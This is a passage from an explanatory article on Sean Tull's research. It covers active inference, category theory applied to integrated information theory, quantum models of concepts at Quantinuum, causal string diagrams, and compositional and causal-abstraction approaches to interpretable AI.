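where F(π) is low if the policy explains the present observation well. G(π), the expected free energy, is low if the policy's predicted observations match the preferences and leave little uncertainty. Earlier accounts justified the formula by treating G as part of the prior. Tull and colleagues derive it by writing the exact plan as a diagram with three factors and replacing two of them by free energies.

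Both replacements are approximations with no bound on the error, and they can change the probabilities given to policies. In one simple case, an agent likes two outcomes equally and has two policies that fit its habits and present observation equally well. The first policy leads to each outcome half the time, the second always leads to the same one, and the hidden state determines the outcome under both. The exact plan gives each policy a probability of 1/2, but the formula gives the first 2/3, because G favors policies whose outcomes match the whole spread of preferences.

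The paper's other main result concerns models made of smaller models. Tull and colleagues define free energy for an open model, one that still has input wires, and prove that the free energy of a composite is the sum

$$F = F_1 + F_2$$

when the agent holds separate beliefs for the two parts. For models side by side, the terms are independent. For models in sequence, the second model's belief about its input serves as the observation for the first. Friston's programme needs something like this, since it applies free energy to single neurons as well as to whole brains, and Tull and colleagues conclude that an agent can minimise the total by working within each part. In a sequence, though, the terms share a belief, so an adjustment that lowers F₂ can raise F₁.

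Other researchers have since tried to connect free energy with IIT directly. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, trained simulated agents to steer around a track without touching its walls. Lower free energy was associated with higher integrated information, weakly in some cases and more strongly in larger models. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which cites Kleiner and Tull, also proposes a connection between the two theories.

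### Objections, and the standing of IIT

The philosopher Holly Andersen told Stuart that the team was on an exciting path, but that more features of consciousness itself should constrain the mathematics. Andersen added that any such project is "on the hook for empirical adequacy". Stuart's article includes no reply from the team, and the 2023 paper does not provide one, since its theorems are about the formalism and lead to no new experiment.

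Kleiner has since argued that the difficulty affects the whole field. Experimenters compare the experience a theory predicts from the brain with the experience they infer from a person's report or behaviour. If the prediction and the inference can vary independently, one can change the inner workings without changing the reports, so the prediction changes and the inference does not. Kleiner's dissertation proves that under this condition experiments could always falsify any theory with even minimal content.

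*Category theory in consciousness science* (2024), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, is a broader assessment. It suggests that category theory might help in comparing theories and in approaching the question of why there is experience at all, but calls for a better categorical account of experience and its structure. The 2020 papers are also weak on this point, since their experience spaces contain little more than intensity and distance. Kleiner and Tull wanted to better understand how such spaces relate to what experience is like, and Kleiner later proposed a definition of mathematical structure for conscious experience.

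In IIT 4.0, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published in 2023, Φ is a sum that includes relations between overlapping parts. The generalised algorithm of 2020 can accommodate a new distance but not these relations.

The theory has some experimental support. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues count this in IIT's favour, but note that weaker versions of IIT and arguably rival theories explain it equally well. They also conclude that Φ is still not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. They argue that IIT would need to be reformulated in terms of continuous fields to fit modern physics, which goes well beyond the extensions of 2020. The dispute continued in 2025,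 with papers from a group of critics under the name IIT-Concerned and from Tononi and colleagues.

Tull told Stuart that, in IIT, "Most things in the universe have a non-zero phi". The theory also requires a conscious system to have a higher phi than every system that overlaps with it, so the quote does not imply that most things are conscious. Barrett and colleagues accept that IIT implies at least a primitive form of consciousness throughout space, and do not count this against it. Tull also described the relation between consciousness in IIT and the collapse of quantum states as an open question. Kleiner's dissertation also includes two theorems, separate from the papers with Tull, on conditions under which present-day AI systems could not be conscious.

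## Cambridge Quantum, Quantinuum and interpretable AI

Tull moved from the university to industry while the work on consciousness was still going on. The exact date of the move is not on record, and Tull's Oxford staff page gives no end date for the postdoctoral post. By December 2020 Tull was at Cambridge Quantum Computing, a British quantum software company, which *Monoidal Categories for Formal Concept Analysis* (Tull, 2020) lists as Tull's address.

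Cambridge Quantum then combined with Honeywell Quantum Solutions, which built quantum computers, to form Quantinuum, according to Ross Duncan's profile in The Org, a company directory. The directory lists Coecke's post at Quantinuum as starting in December 2021, and a March 2022 paper co-authored by Tull still carried both company names.

Coecke was Quantinuum's chief scientist and led its Compositional Intelligence team in Oxford. The Quantinuum job notice that places Tull in this team also names Robin Lorenz and Vincent Wang. The advertised post covers interpretable AI and quantum natural language processing, which represents the meaning of sentences as quantum circuits. A second undated notice, Quantinuum's *Research Scientist diagrammatic photonics and applied ZX-calculus*, also lists a share in a quantum gravity grant. Tull's other senior colleague was Stephen Clark, the company's head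 of AI. According to Quantinuum's *Meet Professor Bob Coecke*, in 2008 Clark, Coecke and Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh developed DisCoCat, a method that computes the meaning of a sentence from its grammar and the meanings of its words.

Coecke has since left Quantinuum and is writing two books and developing quantum music. Coecke gives no leaving date but reports "some 7 years" as chief scientist, which must include time at Cambridge Quantum before Coecke's Oxford professorship ended in January 2021. Tull was still at Quantinuum when Lorenz and Tull's paper appeared in February 2026.

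### Concepts as regions of a space

In industry, Tull first worked on concepts. His December 2020 paper starts from tables of objects and their attributes. In its example, cat and kitten are the only animals that are feline, and feline is the only attribute they share, so the two animals and the attribute together make up a formal concept. Tull wanted to use such concepts as word meanings in DisCoCat, and proved that an existing way to multiply two tables meets the requirements for parallel composition.

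In a table like this, an animal is either feline or not. Most human concepts have vaguer boundaries, and Tull (2021) modelled these in *A Categorical Semantics of Fuzzy Concepts in Conceptual Spaces*, using a theory by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. Gärdenfors represents each domain, such as colour or taste, as a space, and a concept as a convex region, so anything between two instances of red is also red. A fuzzy concept instead gives each point x a degree of membership C(x) from 0 to 1. Convexity then requires that a point between two others has a degree of membership at least as high as the lower of theirs.

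Tull found that this requirement can fail when one combines domains by multiplying degrees. Take C(x) = 1 − x/2 on one domain and D(y) = (y² + 1)/2 on another, with x and y between 0 and 1. Each meets the requirement on its own. Their product is 1/2 at (0, 0) and again at (1, 1), but only about 0.47 halfway between. Tull's solution is a stricter condition, log-concavity:

$$C(p\,x + (1-p)\,y) \ \ge\ C(x)^p\, C(y)^{1-p} \quad \text{for } 0 \le p \le 1.$$

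This definition excludes D, and multiplying two functions that satisfy it gives another that does. Tull proved that no wider definition lets fuzzy concepts meet Gärdenfors's requirement, combine across domains and include a few basic examples, such as straight-line functions. Bell-shaped Gaussian curves and ordinary convex regions satisfy the definition, as does any quantum effect, viewed as a function on density matrices.

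### Learning concepts from pictures

Gaussians are also convenient for neural networks, and in *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), Razin Shaikh and Sara Sabrina Zemljič, with Tull and Clark, used them to learn concepts from images. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network compresses an image into a Gaussian in a space of few dimensions, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from a point drawn from that Gaussian. Shaikh and colleagues gave each domain its own dimension and each word a Gaussian on its domain's dimension. During training, the encoding of a picture labelled "red" moves towards the Gaussian for red, which also adjusts.

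Each picture shows a square, triangle or circle in one of three colours, three sizes and three vertical positions. The model names the colour of a new picture by picking the word whose Gaussian has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the picture's encoding. In one trained model, blue, green and red had means of −0.77, −0.08 and 0.83. If the encoder places a picture at 0.70 with a variance of 0.02, the divergence is about 0.3 from red, 23 from green and 74 from blue.

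Shaikh and colleagues also trained versions with fewer labels per picture, and used more pictures to compensate. These are the shares of 300 test pictures that each version classified correctly:

| Domain | 4 labels each, 3,000 pictures | 2 labels each, 6,000 pictures | 1 label each, 12,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
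| Position | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Shaikh and colleagues point out that the task is trivial for an ordinary image classifier. They used the task to check that the learned concepts work as concepts. Better evidence of this is that the model arranged seven colours in rainbow order without being given the order. But the researchers specified which dimension was for colour and which for size, so the model did not learn the domains on its own.

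Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts*, kept the coloured shapes but replaced the Gaussians with a quantum model. A neural network maps each image to the parameters of a quantum circuit, which prepares a quantum state. Each concept is an effect, and applying it to the state gives the degree to which the image fits the concept. For a concept such as red, which concerns only colour, the model discards the other domains. Entangled effects can represent correlations between domains, such as those in Tull's example from the earlier, classical work, a banana that is typically yellow and sweet or green and bitter. Separate conditions on colour and taste that allow both kinds would also allow a green, sweet banana, but an entangled effect can favour the two typical combinations.

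Tull and colleagues simulated the quantum circuits on an ordinary computer, and claimed neither a quantum advantage nor quantum processes in the brain. The journal article *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) brought the work together. When Quantinuum (2024) publicised the work, its founder, Ilyas Khan, predicted that the company's research "will fundamentally affect the next generation of AI systems", but results on coloured shapes against a plain background are thin evidence for that.

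### Interventions as cuts in a diagram

In his other line of work at the company, Tull studied cause and effect with Lorenz. A causal model lists variables and, for each one, a mechanism that sets its value from those of its direct causes. Their 2023 paper *Causal models in string diagrams* draws each mechanism as a box, with copying dots where wires branch, and builds on earlier diagrams by Bart Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Fabio Zanasi.

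Suppose half the patients with an illness have a severe case. Doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. With the drug, 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases recover. Without it, the figures are 30% and 80%. On the left is the causal model. On the right is the same model after an intervention that gives everyone the drug:

```
         | recovery                    | recovery
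   +-----------+                 +-----------+
   |  outcome  |                 |  outcome  |
   +-----------+                 +-----------+
     |       | drug                |       | drug
     |   +--------+                |   +--------+
     |   | doctor |                |   |  yes   |
     |   +--------+                |   +--------+
     |       |                     |
     |       |                     |   (discarded)
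     |       |                     |       |
     +---●---+                     +---●---+
         | severity                    | severity
    +---------+                   +---------+
    | illness |                   | illness |
    +---------+                   +---------+
```

The intervention replaces the doctor's box with a fixed value and discards the wire that led into it. Severity still affects the outcome but no longer affects who gets the drug. The right-hand diagram gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%. If the fixed value is "no", the rate is 55%, so the drug helps.

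Observation alone suggests the opposite. In the left-hand diagram, only 58% of the patients who get the drug recover, compared with 70% of those who do not get it, but 80% of the patients who get it are severe cases. The diagrams also cover counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who recovered would have done so without the drug. For these, each mechanism has to be a deterministic box with a separate source of randomness, so that one can keep the patient's random inputs fixed and change only the treatment.

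### Compositional interpretability

In 2024 Tull, Lorenz, Clark, Khan and Coecke extended this approach to AI models in general in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI). Most explainable AI methods are applied to a model after it has been trained. One of them, LIME, explains a single decision, such as a refused loan, by fitting a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on similar applications. The formula shows how important each feature is.

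Tull and colleagues collect several objections to such methods, mainly from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and from Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König:

- The explanation is an approximation. If it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model, and if it is right 90% of the time, it misleads people in the other 10%.
- A heat map of the pixels that mattered does not reveal how the model used them. Rudin notes that the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one image can be nearly the same.
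- Many methods test the model on altered inputs unlike any in its training data, where its behaviour is a poor guide.
- A network that performs well need not use human concepts. Some training techniques even encourage it to spread a concept over many neurons.

Rudin therefore recommends models that people can understand directly, such as short decision trees, for decisions on bail or loans. Rudin's evidence that such models can be as accurate as neural networks comes mostly from structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age or income. Tull and colleagues accept that opaque networks may be more accurate on a wider range of tasks, so they look for richer kinds of transparent model.

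For this, they define a compositional model as a blank string diagram with a functor that fills in its wires and boxes. An interpretation has two parts, either of which may be incomplete. The abstract interpretation gives meanings to the blank diagram, for example that a certain wire stands for brightness. The concrete interpretation gives meanings to particular values, so 0 on this wire might mean dark and 1 bright.

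The definition shows why drawing a model is not enough to understand it. The transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, has a string diagram with boxes for its attention heads, which move information between words. But nobody knows in advance what a given head does, so its box has no interpretation. In a decision tree, by contrast, every box is a readable rule. Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if it has a rich diagram whose parts have meanings. Their examples include causal models, models built on conceptual spaces, and DisCoCirc, Coecke's extension of DisCoCat from sentences to whole texts.

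Such models allow three kinds of explanation:

- No-influence arguments: if no path in the diagram leads from an input to an output, the input cannot affect that output. A lender could show in this way that an applicant's postcode has no effect on the interest rate. In a typical neural network everything connects to everything, so the argument is not available.
- Diagram surgery: one replaces any box with another and sees what changes. Causal interventions are a special case.
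- Rewrite explanations: one uses known equations between pieces of diagram to turn the model's input, step by step, into its output. In a toy example, a model classes a yellow banana as tasty. One equation states that a yellow banana is sweet, and another that anything sweet is tasty.

Rewriting is the most demanding of these because it requires equations, which researchers can build into the model, reward the model for satisfying during training, or look for afterwards. If the equations hold only approximately, errors can also build up over many steps.

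The main question Tull and colleagues leave open is how, and to what extent, a model could learn such a structure from data. In the Conceptual VAE, people chose the domains, and in a causal model they usually choose the variables. Tasks such as open-ended conversation have no obvious diagram to start from, so the case for replacing opaque networks is incomplete without an answer.

### Causal abstraction

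A second approach is to keep the network and relate it to a simpler model. Lorenz and Tull took this up in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* in 2026. In causal abstraction, the low-level model might be a neural network, with every number known, and the high-level model a small causal model that a person can follow. A map τ turns low-level values into high-level ones. The two models also have queries, the questions one can put to them, such as what the output will be after a given intervention. If Q_L is a low-level query from X to Y and Q_H is its high-level counterpart, the consistency equation is

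$$\tau_Y \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau_X.$$

Running the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then running the simple model.

Take two bits as the low level and their parity as the high level, where the parity is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The table shows the parity before and after three low-level processes:

| Bits | Parity at the start | After swapping the bits | After copying the first bit over the second | After setting the second bit to 0 |
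|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the high-level process is "the parity stays the same", the equation holds for swapping but fails for copying, because copying turns 10 into 11 and changes the parity from 1 to 0. Copying does fit a different high-level process, "the parity becomes 0". Setting the second bit to 0 fits no high-level process. The inputs 01 and 10 start with the same parity but end with different ones, so the initial parity is not enough to predict the final one.

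Researchers had proposed many versions of causal abstraction, which Lorenz and Tull sort into two types. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one. For example, "intervene on the parity" becomes "intervene on both bits", whatever the values. An upward abstraction maps particular low-level interventions to high-level ones, so setting the bits to 01 and setting them to 10 both become "set the parity to 1". Most earlier definitions took the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull show that many of them come from a downward abstraction, which they consider more fundamental.

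Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires each mechanism of the simple model to match a definite part of the detailed one. Without this requirement, two models can give the same answer to every query even though their inner workings do not correspond. Lorenz and Tull prove which ordinary abstractions meet the condition, but leave open how often it holds in typical examples. Markus Englberger and Devendra Singh Dhami had independently reached a similar definition in 2025, which Lorenz and Tull say needed a correction.

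The equation only requires processes that compose, so the low-level model can also be a quantum circuit that encodes ordinary data in qubits, applies gates and measures the result. Lorenz and Tull define interventions on such circuits and take first steps towards explaining the circuits with classical causal models. They intend this work for quantum AI, where training could produce circuits as opaque as today's neural networks.

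### A measure of better explanations

Researchers outside Quantinuum have used the 2024 framework in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026), a workshop paper from May 2026, adopts the framework's definition of a compositional model. The team includes researchers from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper adds a condition that the meaning given to a part of the diagram must agree with what that part computes, so anyone who labels a box "detects dogs" has to show that it detects dogs.

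Many explanations can pass this test, including useless ones such as "this box is a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each part to within a chosen error. Among those that qualify, they prefer the shortest, and measure length as

$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}.$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the contents of its boxes. The second measures how hard it is to put those contents into human terms.

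Suppose a model recognises ten animals in ten colours. A single box might need a table of 100 entries, one for each combination. If animal and colour do not interact, two boxes with ten entries each are enough. Gauderis and colleagues call such a change a compressive refinement, and prove that it improves the explanation exactly when the reduction in the first term is at least as large as any increase in the second.

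A computer can minimise the first term, but the second depends on the person. Shorter descriptions are certain to be better only if the code used to measure them gives shorter lengths to models that people find easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest building this preference into the code, for instance by favouring sparse models. The theorems do not establish whether the preference matches what people understand, which is an empirical question.

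Their method partly addresses the question that Tull and colleagues left open, since it looks for structure inside an existing network. Gauderis and colleagues present it as a preliminary step to causal abstraction, which needs a candidate explanation to test. They also cite a 2025 result by Denis Sutter and colleagues that bears on Lorenz and Tull's approach. It shows that without limits on how complicated the map τ may be, one can match almost any high-level explanation to any network. Gauderis and colleagues have not yet automated the search on real networks. They suggest doing so with tensor networks, which break a large array of numbers into smaller linked ones.
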